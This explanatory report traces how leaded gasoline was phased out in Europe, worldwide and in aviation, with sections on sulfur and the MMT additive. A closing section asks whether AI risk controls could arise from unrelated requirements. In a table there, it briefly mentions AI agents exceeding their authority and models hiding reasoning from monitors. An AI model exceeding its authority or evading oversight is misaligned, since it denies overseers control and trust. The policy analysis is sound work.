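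Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark then supported the British request. The Commission proposed a new law in May 1984, and in March 1985 the Community's environment ministers agreed to let members introduce unleaded gasoline immediately. The resulting Directive 85/210 required every member to have it on sale by October 1989. Britain wanted to protect children and Germany wanted to protect forests, and both aims required unleaded gasoline.

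Haigh calls it pure chance that the two concerns arose together, and thinks the member states might not have agreed, or not so soon, without both. This is plausible because the directive needed unanimous approval, so Britain, which had opposed a ban on lead in the 1970s, could have blocked it. West Germany might have gone ahead alone, but it would have risked a trade dispute and left German drivers without suitable fuel abroad. Haigh also wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a lead-tolerant converter, which Johnson Matthey had been trying to do.

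Sweden and Switzerland, which were outside the Community, also contributed by working together on stricter exhaust limits from the late 1970s (Näsman and Pitteloud, 2022, *The power and limits of expertise*). Neither country could easily introduce converters alone, because cars fitted with them would have run out of unleaded gasoline on a trip across Europe. Sweden also made up only about 2 percent of the European car market in 1980, so foreign manufacturers had little reason to build special models for it.

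In August 1984 the two countries joined West Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Finland, Austria, Canada and Liechtenstein in what became known as the Stockholm Group. The members agreed to introduce unleaded gasoline and the American 1983 model-year exhaust limits as quickly as possible. Swedish experts adapted the American limits and tests to European legal requirements, which saved other governments much of the technical work.

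West Germany's decision mattered most to the car industry. From 1979 to 1983, Swedish carmakers and importers had campaigned publicly against unleaded gasoline and American exhaust limits. They largely dropped their opposition once West Germany, an important market, announced the same policy. The West German government's commitment was decisive in Europe, much as GM's commitment to converters had strengthened the case for unleaded gasoline in the United States.

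French carmakers remained opposed to strict exhaust limits. They exported many small cars, and a converter adds proportionally more to the price of a cheap car than an expensive one. The Community therefore agreed on strict limits for large cars first, in 1988, then for small cars in 1989 and all cars in 1991. In practice, every new gasoline car sold in the Community from October 1993 needed a three-way converter. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden had imposed similar limits since 1987 or 1988.

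Europe thus regulated the supply of unleaded gasoline several years before its exhaust limits required converters on every new car. Otherwise, the Community's member states could have faced the same deadlock as American carmakers and oil companies, with more difficulties at every border.

### How taxes sold unleaded gasoline

West Germany required filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline in 1985, but Community trade rules did not yet let it ban the leaded kind. It used taxes to make unleaded cheaper. Hagner gives the following differences for regular gasoline:

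| Period | Tax advantage for unleaded, per litre | Average pump price of unleaded compared with leaded, per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1985 | none | 7 pfennigs more |
| From April 1985 | 4 pfennigs | about 2 pfennigs more |
| 1986 | 7 pfennigs | about 2 pfennigs less |

Unleaded gasoline made up about 1 percent of the German market in 1985. Its share rose to 10 percent in 1986 and 40 percent in 1988, when the government banned leaded regular gasoline, and reached nearly 100 percent in 1997.

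Factors other than price also discouraged drivers from buying unleaded. In 1986, owners of cars that could run on unleaded bought it for only about 15 percent of their gasoline. Some newspapers and broadcasters warned that it contained more benzene, which causes cancer, and that it would increase fuel consumption. Many garages and filling stations also advised against it because they did not want to pay for new equipment. Some carmakers were still building engines with soft valve seats, and drivers who had used leaded premium had to have their engines adjusted for unleaded's lower octane.

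Independent filling stations had particular trouble, as small American retailers had feared they would. Many had to install new tanks and pumps, whereas a large company's station could often relabel an existing pump. Independents had relied on cheap imports from Rotterdam, but traders there offered no surplus unleaded gasoline until 1987, so the independents had to buy from large German refiners, who were also their competitors. The government subsidised the independents' investment, but they still lost market share.

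A separate tax exemption encouraged cleaner cars. Simple changes to a car, or an oxidation catalyst without electronic control, cost about 450 to 750 marks. The exemption could save a small car's owner between 911 and 1,638 marks, which more than paid for the equipment. Retailers and refiners kept part of the fuel subsidy instead of passing it on to drivers. One economist estimated that they kept 540 million marks in 1987 and 1988.

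West Germany's tax advantage for unleaded gasoline encouraged many drivers whose cars had no catalytic converters to switch before they replaced their cars. A 1988 Shell study found that unleaded could make up 83 percent of German gasoline sales if everyone whose car could run on it used it. American drivers of older cars could also choose unleaded, but they usually had to pay more for it.

Britain introduced a lower tax on unleaded gasoline in 1987. Millstone says the government did so to help cars with converters, not because it had accepted the evidence of harm to children. That may explain the timing, but Britain had asked for lead-free gasoline on health grounds in 1983, and the directive required it to have the fuel on sale by 1989 in any case. Official monitoring of lead in British children's blood then ended, so there is little evidence of how much they benefited.

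### What ended leaded sales in Europe

Drivers switched to unleaded much faster in some European countries than in others. By 1995 it made up more than 80 percent of the market in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Austria, but less than 30 percent in France, Greece and Portugal. Two Swedish economists, Löfgren and Hammar, found that the price of leaded gasoline and the spread of cars with converters mattered most. They also stressed the need to tell drivers that most cars without converters could use unleaded safely.

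Lead emissions had fallen a long way before either influence had much effect. Needleman and Gee's chapter includes estimates of the lead that road traffic emitted in Europe:

| Year | Lead emissions, tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 31,000 |
| 1975 | 119,000 |
| 1985 | 62,000 |
| 1990 | 42,000 |
| 1995 | 19,500 |

About 57 percent of the fall between 1975 and 1995 had happened by 1985, when few European drivers could buy unleaded gasoline. Traffic grew over that decade, so that earlier fall must have come mainly from limits on the lead in each litre. Unleaded gasoline caused much of the fall after 1985, although some countries, including Britain, were still reducing the lead in their leaded grades.

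These figures qualify the economist Lovei's 1998 conclusion, cited by Hagner, that high-income countries introduced unleaded gasoline mainly for catalysts rather than out of concern for health or the environment. The conclusion fits West Germany's 1983 decision reasonably well, though the Germans wanted catalysts to protect forests. It fits Britain less well and does not account for the earlier lead limits, which removed more lead. Hagner traces the unleaded decision to the forest damage but considers the 1970s limits a health precaution.

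Sales of leaded gasoline in the European Union ended in 2000, according to Fuels & Lubes. By then most European cars could run on unleaded. The Aarhus Protocol, a 1998 international agreement, also committed countries outside the Union to phase out leaded gasoline.

### The Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles

In 2002, drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded gasoline. That year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) helped form the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, a group of governments, companies, international organisations and independent experts. UNEP ran its secretariat, and it grew to more than 75 members. Ipieca, an association of oil and gas companies, was a founding member, so the campaign included companies that would have to make or supply unleaded gasoline.

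UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* reports that the Partnership supported 86 of the 117 countries. The Partnership gave technical advice, ran public information campaigns and encouraged investment in refineries. When the phaseout was complete, Ipieca's director credited joint work with ending the use of leaded gasoline in all 117. UNEP's figure implies that 31 countries made the change without the Partnership's direct support, and some of the 86 might eventually have done so too.

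Sub-Saharan Africa was the first major success. Ghana's environment minister, Kwaku Afriyie, said his country was one of five in West Africa to join the early regional workshops and declarations. The Partnership publicised studies of lead and exposed illegal practices, and public tests found high levels of lead in people's blood. Afriyie said this made Ghana more determined to remove lead from its fuel. Blood tests had also stirred public opinion in Tokyo in 1970, although those results were more doubtful.

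UNEP reports that sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2006. This took about four years from the start of the campaign, while the United States took more than twenty years to go from the first unleaded pumps to the final ban. African governments could use refining methods and engines that had been in use elsewhere for decades. They also did not have to wait for drivers to buy new cars, because most older cars could run on unleaded gasoline.

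Governments had two practical worries, both familiar from richer countries. The first was the cost of replacing the octane that lead had provided. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, listed refinery investment and concerns about fuel prices among the difficulties the Partnership had overcome. American and West German experience suggested that the cost would be manageable. Small or old refineries might have faced higher costs, but countries could import unleaded gasoline instead.

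The other worry was that unleaded gasoline would wear out older engines. The same fear had prolonged leaded sales in Japan and the United States. By 2002, the Partnership's technical advisers could cite the good record of the US Army and other large fleets on unleaded as strong evidence against it, although this record could not rule out damage to every old vehicle.

### Where no exhaust limit required a converter

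The Partnership campaigned much more on health than on converters. When leaded gasoline ended in 2021, Andersen urged governments to adopt cleaner vehicle standards now that they had cleaner fuel. Unlike the United States, many countries had evidently removed lead without first setting exhaust limits that required converters.

Converters still gave these countries another reason to switch. UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'* mentions the millions of used vehicles that poorer countries import from Europe, the United States and Japan. Many would have left the factory with a converter, which leaded gasoline would poison. Even where no law required converters, unleaded gasoline could keep one working if a previous owner had not already removed or ruined it.

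The converter probably made a larger contribution indirectly. By the time the Partnership began, carmakers had been designing engines for unleaded gasoline for about thirty years, and refiners in rich countries had replaced lead with other sources of octane. That experience made the change cheaper and easier to defend in countries where converters were rare. A government persuaded by health evidence to give up lead still needed a replacement fuel. The Partnership later used the same approach to campaign for less sulfur in fuel.

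### Resistance, bribery and the last sales

The spread of unleaded gasoline threatened the business of the companies that made TEL, because it left them fewer countries to sell to. Andersen said their resistance was one of the Partnership's obstacles. At the press conference announcing the end of leaded gasoline, she also spoke of court cases in the United States and Britain and of threats against UNEP's local partners. In some countries, war or leftover stocks of TEL delayed the switch.

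Millstone reports in Needleman and Gee that former senior executives of Octel, the British additive maker whose business now belongs to Innospec, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep allowing TEL in gasoline. The convictions do not establish how long the bribes delayed either country's switch to unleaded. Both governments also had refining costs and fuel prices to consider, and Iraq was at war for part of the period.

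By 2007 leaded gasoline made up a negligible part of world sales, down from more than half in 1996, according to Fuels & Lubes. The last few countries took another fourteen years to phase it out. Algeria's energy ministry announced in June 2021 that it would remove lead from all grades. It had planned to let the national oil company, Sonatrach, sell leaded gasoline until the end of the year, but UNEP found that stocks had run out by July.

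### Estimates of the worldwide benefit

UNEP announced the end of leaded gasoline for cars on August 30, 2021, saying it would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion every year. Both figures, which news reports repeated, came from a study that UNEP had commissioned and cites as Hatfield's 2011 article in the *Journal of Environmental Health*. According to UNEP, children would account for about 125,000 of the deaths prevented each year.

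Nobody can count these deaths directly, so the estimate compares a world without leaded gasoline to one in which people had kept using it. This requires assumptions about how much of the lead in people's blood came from gasoline, how many deaths that lead would have caused, and what value to place on each death or other loss. UNEP's summary gives only the totals, so readers cannot tell from it how much the totals depend on each assumption.

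One source of doubt is how much lead exposure came from gasoline. UNEP attributes at least 90 percent of human exposure to leaded gasoline, while the EPA estimated about half for the average American in the 1970s. American blood lead fell by more than 90 percent during the phaseout, but manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and household paint, so crediting gasoline with the whole decline would overstate its effect.

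The number of adult deaths depends mainly on how lead affects the heart and blood vessels. UN Secretary-General António Guterres mentioned heart disease, strokes and cancer when he welcomed the end of leaded gasoline. The EPA did not rely on such deaths when it set its 1985 limits, but leaving them out would now be hard to justify because later research, as Needleman and Gee note, has strengthened the link between lead and high blood pressure. Predicting the number of deaths worldwide is still difficult because countries differ in exposure to lead and in how many people die of heart disease for other reasons.

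The money value is even less certain. If the whole $2.45 trillion came from preventing the 1.2 million deaths, each prevented death would be worth about $2 million. That figure would be lower if the total also includes higher intelligence and lower crime, which UNEP lists among the benefits. Estimates of the gain in intelligence vary widely. Needleman and Gee cite a calculation that lower blood lead was worth between $100 billion and $300 billion for each year's American newborns.

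The totals are also a poor measure of what the Partnership itself achieved, because they cover the benefit of eliminating leaded gasoline everywhere, including countries such as Japan and the United States that had finished before 2002. Guterres said in 2021 that ending its use "will prevent more than one million premature deaths each year". If that estimate is right, most of the benefit began years before Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline.

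## How much the converter explains: US figures, aviation fuel, sulfur and manganese

Ending leaded gasoline in the United States took both cars that needed unleaded fuel and limits on how much lead refineries could put in each gallon. Newell and Rogers cite Holley and Anderson's 1989 review for the EPA, which estimated that the limits accounted for about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead from 1979 to 1988. That leaves about 64 percent for turnover, the replacement of older cars by cars with converters. The same review estimated that the limits and turnover together had cut lead as much by 1981 as turnover alone would have by around 1987.

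### What the 36 percent measures

According to Newell and Rogers, the 36 percent amounts to more than half a million tons of lead, which implies a total reduction of about 1.4 million tons. Refiners used only a little over 200,000 tons a year in 1973, so the total must be the sum of the lead avoided in every year from 1979 to 1988, not a drop in annual use.

The calculation would attribute a smaller share of the fall in lead use to the limits if it began in 1975. The limits took effect in October 1979. By then carmakers had been selling converter cars for five years, and models from 1975 onward made up more than two fifths of the cars on the road. Most of the fall in lead use before then came from those cars.

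The comparison between 1981 and 1987 probably leaves out most misfueling, which makes turnover look more effective than it was. In 1981 large refiners could use an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon across all gasoline. If leaded gasoline would have contained 2 grams per gallon without any limits, turnover alone would have reached that average once leaded fell to 25 percent of sales. The EPA projected that this would happen around 1987 if every driver used the right fuel, but in 1992 with misfueling. This check is rough, partly because small refiners had looser limits.

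### Why the shares depend on the order of the calculation

Total lead use is the number of leaded gallons multiplied by the lead in each gallon. Fleet turnover reduced the number of leaded gallons, and the limits reduced the lead in each one. The next table shows the effect of each change alone and then of both together. It is based on an assumed 1973 average of 2.5 grams per gallon and the EPA's projection that 32 percent of gasoline would be leaded in 1988.

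| | Leaded share of sales | Lead per leaded gallon | Lead per 100 gallons of all gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | about 100% | 2.5 g | 250 g |
| 1988, turnover only | 32% | 2.5 g | 80 g |
| 1988, 0.10 g limit only | 100% | 0.10 g | 10 g |
| 1988, both | 32% | 0.10 g | 3.2 g |

Together the two changes remove about 247 grams. If turnover is counted first, it accounts for 170 grams, or 69 percent, and the limit accounts for the rest. If the limit is counted first, it accounts for 240 grams, or 97 percent, which leaves only about 7 grams for turnover. Both orders are arithmetically correct. Holley and Anderson's estimate counts turnover first, because it attributes to the limits only what they added to reductions already under way.

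History gives some reason to prefer that order. Refiners met the 0.10-gram limit in 1986 partly with equipment they had bought to make unleaded gasoline for converter cars. In 1973 the same limit would have forced them to replace the octane that lead provided in nearly the whole gasoline supply at once. Still, strict limits could greatly reduce lead without converters. West Germany, which Hagner describes as the first member of the European Community to regulate gasoline lead, cut the lead in each litre by three quarters before unleaded gasoline went on sale there.

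### Turnover as the converter's effect

American drivers had been replacing old cars for half a century while nearly all gasoline remained leaded, so turnover alone did not reduce lead use. Many 1971 models could run on unleaded gasoline, but their owners had little reason to look for it. Turnover began to reduce lead use reliably only when new cars needed unleaded fuel. The 64 percent is therefore mostly the effect of converters, together with the rules that put unleaded pumps in filling stations and narrow fuel inlets on new cars.

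The converter also explains part of the 36 percent. Large refiners that had invested in unleaded production supported strict limits in 1982, and the EPA cited damage to converters as one of its two legal grounds for the 1985 cuts.

What would have happened without converters is much harder to estimate. Lead use would have stayed higher through the late 1970s, which might have pushed the EPA or Congress to enforce health limits sooner. Or refiners, with no new market for unleaded gasoline, might have fought those limits longer. Holley and Anderson's figures can't be used to tell which is more likely, because they compare turnover with and without limits and don't cover the case where new cars still ran on leaded fuel.

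### Whether the health gain was an accident

Barry Nussbaum, who was the EPA's chief statistician for more than a decade, told Kevin Drum of Mother Jones that the phaseout began because the EPA wanted less smog, which required converters, which required unleaded gasoline. Drum calls the resulting drop in airborne lead "basically a happy accident".

This fits the January 1973 order on unleaded gasoline, but not the health-based limits on lead that the EPA issued that December. Nussbaum was a young analyst at the agency in the late 1970s, so he probably took no part in either decision. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the December rule, give a different account in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), calling it a clear example of science successfully affecting public policy. They were judging their own work, but the rule's long discussion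 of children, dust and blood lead supports their account of its purpose. Galst and Glavinskas likewise treat the rule as the first success of researchers and advocates working to remove lead.

The EPA postponed those limits until October 1979, so most of the health gain in the late 1970s came from converter cars. That gain was a side effect of smog control, but the agency had expected and wanted it. When it set the limits in 1973, it was already counting on sales of unleaded gasoline for converter cars to help reduce people's exposure to lead.

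Health evidence may also have saved the limits in 1979. Nussbaum told Drum that President Jimmy Carter was considering whether to halt them because refiners get slightly less gasoline from a barrel of crude oil when they use less lead, which mattered after the 1973 oil embargo. Meanwhile, the Department of Housing and Urban Development was seeking more money to remove lead paint from old homes, and the EPA looked at children's blood lead as part of that effort.

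Nussbaum drew a chart in which the blood lead of Black and Hispanic children rose and fell with gasoline lead and peaked every summer. Carter saw how high the levels were and decided to continue the phaseout, saying he did not want a policy that might particularly harm those two groups. This account is Nussbaum's own recollection, decades later. Drum adds that the analysts were partly wrong to blame the summer peaks on extra driving. Later research pointed to lead that had settled in soil and blew back into the air when the ground dried.

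By 1985 the EPA was openly giving both public health and the protection of catalytic converters as reasons for limiting lead in gasoline, and Schwartz and colleagues described both as its goals since 1973. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) described the new limits as protection for public health and the environment, and listed misfueling and engine tampering as two major factors behind them. The National Academies also attribute the end of lead in car fuel to both concern about lead in the air and the adoption of converters.

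### Aviation gasoline, where no converter needed protection

Small aircraft with piston engines burn aviation gasoline, or avgas. The usual American grade, 100LL, still contains TEL. UNEP's 2021 announcement that leaded gasoline had ended covered only fuel for cars. Piston aircraft have no catalytic converters, so health is the only argument for removing lead from avgas.

In 2023, fifty years after setting its first health-based limits for cars, the EPA found that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. *Unleaded Avgas Airport Playbook Lands Before Final FAA Plan* (Ryan, 2026) describes aviation gasoline (avgas) as the largest American source of lead in the air. The review *Positive outcomes from U.S. lead regulations* calls the amount minor compared with former emissions and warns that old paint and contaminated soil can still harm children.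 The EPA's finding does not itself limit lead, and a law passed in 2024 keeps leaded avgas on sale until the end of 2030.

The same law directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan the change to unleaded fuel, and the agency published its final plan on July 30, 2026. According to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, the FAA aims to eliminate leaded avgas by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, where fuel is harder to distribute. It has not yet set detailed schedules for the nationwide change. Days before the plan came out, the FAA's deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*).

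Octane is the main technical obstacle. High-compression aircraft engines need a fuel that strongly resists knock, and an engine failure is far more dangerous in the air than on a road. The FAA now considers a drop-in replacement, meaning a fuel that every aircraft could use without changes, "not feasible", according to AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, from the main American association of aircraft owners and pilots. Three fuels were competing to replace 100LL in late 2026:

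| Fuel | Developer | Route to approval | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | GAMI | Certificates for listed models | Approved; in FAA comparison tests |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | Certificates for listed models; also seeking approval across the fleet | Approved for many models; tests on high-compression engines continuing |
| UL100 | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Approval across the fleet | Approval still pending |

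*FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to the approved list for 100R. Swift's German company says these approvals cover about 70 percent of aircraft types. The rest are more demanding, and *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center* (Ryan, 2026) describes a test program for higher-compression engines. Swift expects more approvals in 2027. UL100 is behind an earlier schedule. AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*, which uses an older name for the fuel, gave September 2026 as the expected end of testing, but the FAA now expects to finish comparing the three fuels in spring 2027.

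Before an aircraft can use an approved unleaded fuel, it needs at least a new fuel placard, revised operating information and a logbook entry, and some aircraft also need changes to the engine or fuel system. Each developer supports mixing its fuel with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none supports mixing it with another developer's unleaded fuel. The FAA expects the market to choose among the fuels and admits that the country could split into regions with incompatible ones, which would increase the risk of misfueling. Carmakers and refiners avoided this problem in the 1970s because any gasoline that met the EPA's specification for unleaded could go into any car with a catalytic converter.

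The environmental law group Earthjustice and other organizations think the FAA is moving too slowly. Their *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*, sent in March 2026, object that some 175,000 piston aircraft may still burn leaded fuel although nearly all of them have an approved alternative. The FAA's caution about mixing fuels and engine performance is reasonable for some aircraft but less convincing for those that could already use an unleaded grade.

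Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego shows that offering unleaded fuel can do little by itself to replace leaded fuel. It began selling UL94, a lower-octane unleaded fuel, in November 2024. AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* reports that over two years the airport sold more than 1 million gallons of leaded avgas and just over 24 gallons of UL94. Many aircraft cannot use UL94, and the sales figures do not show how many pilots could have used it but chose leaded fuel because of price or habit.

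Federal policy on aviation fuel also differs from the 1973 rule for cars, which put unleaded pumps in place ahead of demand. The FAA (2026) encourages airports to offer unleaded fuel but requires them to keep selling 100LL until safe alternatives for the whole fleet are widely available.

Europe is also still using leaded avgas. In October 2026, AVweb's *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe* reported that the European Union's aviation safety agency had accepted the expanded American approvals for 100R. Eight airports in Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium were selling it, and one distributor was charging slightly less for it than for 100LL. Swift says Britain's aviation authority has also accepted the approvals (Aviation Week, *Swift 100R Unleaded Avgas Approvals Grow In Europe*). In November, federal investigators were asking Alaska pilots about fuel supply and costs (Ryan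 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*).

Aviation gasoline supports the claim that converters hastened the end of leaded gasoline in cars, but it doesn't show by how much, because aircraft differ from cars in more than their lack of converters. They stay in service for decades, need safety approval for changes, and use too little fuel to attract the investment that refiners made for cars. The countries that gave up leaded gasoline without requiring converters show that health concerns can be enough reason to switch when a proven replacement already exists. Converters had created a mass market for unleaded car gasoline by 1975, but nothing comparable happened for aviation gasoline.

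### Sulfur and the exhaust limits of the 2000s

The EPA used the same approach again with sulfur, which also makes catalysts less effective. Sulfur is already in crude oil, so refiners have to remove it, whereas they could eliminate lead by no longer adding it. In the engine, sulfur burns mainly to sulfur dioxide, which settles on the catalyst and takes up space where pollutants would react. According to *Fuel quality for catalyst, adsorber and filter performance*, from AECC, a European association of emission control companies, one tankful of high-sulfur gasoline immediately reduces a catalyst's performance, but low-sulfur fuel normally restores it. Sulfur can also permanently change the catalyst's coating.

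Sulfur harms converters less than lead does, and early converters worked on gasoline with far more sulfur than is now legal. Sulfur became a bigger problem as exhaust limits tightened. A modern converter removes more than 98 percent of the pollutants, according to MECA's *The Impact of Gasoline Fuel Sulfur on Catalytic Emission Control Systems* (2013). If sulfur reduces that from 98 to 97 percent, emissions rise by half. A drop from 80 to 79 percent would raise them by only 5 percent.

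In December 1999 the EPA completed its Tier 2 rule, which combined stricter exhaust limits for cars and light trucks with a limit on sulfur in gasoline. A 2001 rule did the same for heavy trucks and highway diesel. It cut the diesel sulfur limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 15 so that new trucks could use particulate filters and catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides. Sulfur also adds directly to the particles in diesel exhaust that filters must catch.

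| Fuel | Sulfur limit, ppm by weight | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| US gasoline, Tier 2 | 30 on average, 80 at most when leaving the refinery | 2006 |
| US highway diesel | 15 | 2006 |
| US gasoline, Tier 3 | 10 on average | 2017 |
| European Union gasoline | 150, then 50, then 10 | 2000, 2005, 2009 |

An average of 30 ppm is about 0.08 grams of sulfur per gallon, somewhat more than the 0.05 grams of lead that the EPA allowed in unleaded gasoline. In 2013, MECA argued that 30 ppm was still too high. Its members make emission controls, so it had a commercial interest in fuel that made those products work better, but it based its argument on numerous vehicle studies. In one, researchers ran a car with very low emissions on gasoline with 33 ppm of sulfur and then with 3 ppm. Sulfur impaired the catalysts even at these low levels, most of all in the converter under the floor, which ran cooler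 than the one near the engine. The EPA had proposed the 10 ppm average in March 2013 and adopted it the following year.

The gasoline sulfur rules worked faster than the requirement to sell unleaded because they covered the whole gasoline supply. Drivers had no cheap high-sulfur grade to choose, and converters already on the road benefited without drivers having to replace their cars. MECA estimated that a further cut in sulfur would benefit nearly 250 million cars and trucks.

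### MMT, the disputed manganese additive

Methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MMT) raises octane, as TEL does. The Ethyl Corporation sold both, and American refiners added MMT to unleaded gasoline in the mid-1970s. Whether MMT damages converters has been disputed ever since.

When MMT burns, it leaves manganese compounds that can collect on a catalyst and on the oxygen sensor that helps control the engine. Carmakers argued that these deposits harmed emission controls. *The Effect of Fuel and Oil Additives on Automobile Catalyst Performance* (1990), a review of the research, concluded that manganese, like lead, can reduce catalytic activity and that refiners should keep it to a minimum. AECC says only that metallic additives may leave deposits under some driving conditions. Ethyl maintained that cars could use small amounts of MMT and still meet exhaust limits.

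To restrict lead in order to protect converters, the EPA had needed evidence that lead damaged them. In 1977 Congress required manufacturers of MMT and other new additives to show that their products would not make emission controls fail. Ethyl applied for permission in 1978 and 1981, and the EPA refused both times because MMT might damage converters and raise hydrocarbon emissions.

Ethyl applied again in 1990 with new test data. In 1993 the EPA accepted that up to 8.3 milligrams of manganese per litre, or about 31 milligrams per gallon, would not cause emission controls to fail. It still refused permission in 1994, this time because it was unsure whether breathing manganese was safe. Ethyl sued, and in 1995 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not refuse for that reason. The agency then allowed MMT in American gasoline, except in the cleaner-burning reformulated grades sold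 in smoggy cities.

MMT therefore shows the limit of relying on converter rules to protect health. Lead damaged both converters and people, so a rule written for converters also reduced people's exposure. Once Ethyl had satisfied the EPA about converters, the agency could not use the same provision to keep MMT off the market because of doubts about health. It would have had to make a separate health case, as it had for lead in December 1973.

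The 1993 decision did not resolve the technical dispute. The EPA had asked whether cars would fail their emission limits, and a car with deposits on its catalyst can still pass if the manufacturer left enough margin. Later limits left less margin, so results from early-1990s cars are weak evidence about newer models.

Canadian refiners had used MMT since 1976, and carmakers there wanted the government to stop them. Health Canada had concluded in 1994 that manganese from car exhaust was not a health risk at the levels Canadians breathed, so the government had no health grounds for a ban. In 1997 it instead restricted the import of MMT and its trade between provinces. Ethyl claimed compensation under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Alberta challenged the restriction under Canada's agreement on trade between provinces. A panel ruled for Alberta in June 1998. The government withdrew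 the restriction the next month and paid Ethyl about US$13 million to settle its claim.

Canada gave way because of trade law, and neither case established that MMT was harmless to converters. Carmakers' continued opposition reportedly helped persuade oil companies in some countries to voluntarily stop using MMT.

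## Whether AI risk controls could follow from unrelated technical requirements

Congress set exhaust limits to reduce smog, and lead damaged the catalytic converters that carmakers chose to meet them. Some technical requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) also serve ordinary purposes, such as enforcing export controls, making lending fair and protecting computers from intruders. One of these requirements might reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI, much as the exhaust limits reduced the use of lead, if developers could not meet it while building or running AI in some dangerous way.

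Writers have compared AI with leaded gasoline before, but for other reasons. *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes TEL as a product whose developers ignored their critics, and concludes that people building AI should listen to theirs. It credits the AI researcher John Wentworth with an earlier comparison. *Regulation Works*, an online lesson from Third Bit, stresses that no single tank of leaded gasoline caused a measurable injury, and finds similarly diffuse harm in social media. This section is about how a technical conflict, between lead and the catalytic converter, helped to remove a hazard. The five conditions below are inferred from the history of lead and are not an established test.

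### Five conditions from the lead case

1. People need the device or function for its own reasons. Smog limits led carmakers to install converters, whatever anyone believed about lead and health.
2. The hazard stops the device from working. Lead occupied the platinum in a converter or covered it.
3. Someone can detect the failure. An exhaust test showed the damage, although drivers who misfueled their cars noticed little.
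4. A substitute for the hazardous input is affordable. Unleaded gasoline cost refiners only slightly more to make than leaded.
5. No cheaper fix lets the hazard and the device work together. Lead traps could not catch enough lead, and lead-tolerant catalysts still lost too much of their activity.

Even when all five hold, people may give up the device. The converter pioneer Eugene Houdry gave up on ordinary cars because of leaded fuel and, according to Distillations, built systems for industrial chimneys and forklifts. Only the rules of the 1970s changed the outcome. An AI developer whose monitoring tool conflicts with a more capable model could also drop the tool, unless a rule or a customer requires it.

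A requirement can help with AI risk without meeting these conditions. For example, a gasoline tax that reduced driving would also have reduced lead emissions as a side benefit, but cars would still have run well on leaded fuel. Officials can also reuse a tool built for another purpose. The EPA used evidence on gasoline lead from NHANES II, a general health survey, but the survey itself didn't restrict anything.

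The table lists four AI requirements that might work as the converter did, with the hazard each would have to exclude.

| Requirement | Ordinary purpose | Hazard it would have to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Preventing smuggling | Dangerously large training runs |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Fair lending | Models that nobody can explain |
| Containment of AI agents | Protecting other people's computers | Agents that exceed their authority |
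| Monitoring of written reasoning | Catching misconduct by a model | Models whose reasoning people cannot follow |

### Chip location checks and limits on computing power

Developers train advanced AI on large numbers of specialized chips, mostly Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). Because chips are physical objects that officials can count, controlling them is an attractive way to limit the computing power available for dangerous training. The United States already restricts their export to China, but smugglers have moved some there through other countries.

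The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. In early December 2026, it was close to passage. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June 2026 version of the measure, would have let the Commerce Department choose among several methods for the checks, although the final text may differ. Auditors could visit a data center and count the chips, a trusted company could certify that it still had them all, or the chips could answer messages from a server at a known location.

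That last method uses the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The signal travels to the chip and back, so if the answer arrives t milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip can be at most 150 × t kilometers away. An answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, so a server in Singapore could rule out Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometers away. A slow answer narrows down the location much less, because networks add their own delays. The server also has to verify that the answer came from the right chip.

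Under the June text, the department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify an international AI treaty. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the argument is sound, though limited. Suppose governments agreed to inspect any site with more than 50,000 advanced chips. If the record showed 80,000 in one building, inspectors would know to go there.

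A register of chip locations would not show what the chips were doing. A location check works equally well whether they are training one very capable model or answering questions from thousands of customers. A hazardous use of the chips therefore would not disable the check the way lead disabled the catalytic converter. Using the register, a tool built for export control, to limit computing power would take a further law or treaty.

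The location check would make it hard to hide a cluster of exported chips. An operator could not answer the server truthfully without revealing roughly where the chips were, and failing to answer would also attract attention. This could matter a good deal under a treaty, when a government might want to conceal a training site. But the check only rules out hidden hardware, so a developer could still run a dangerous project openly in an approved building.

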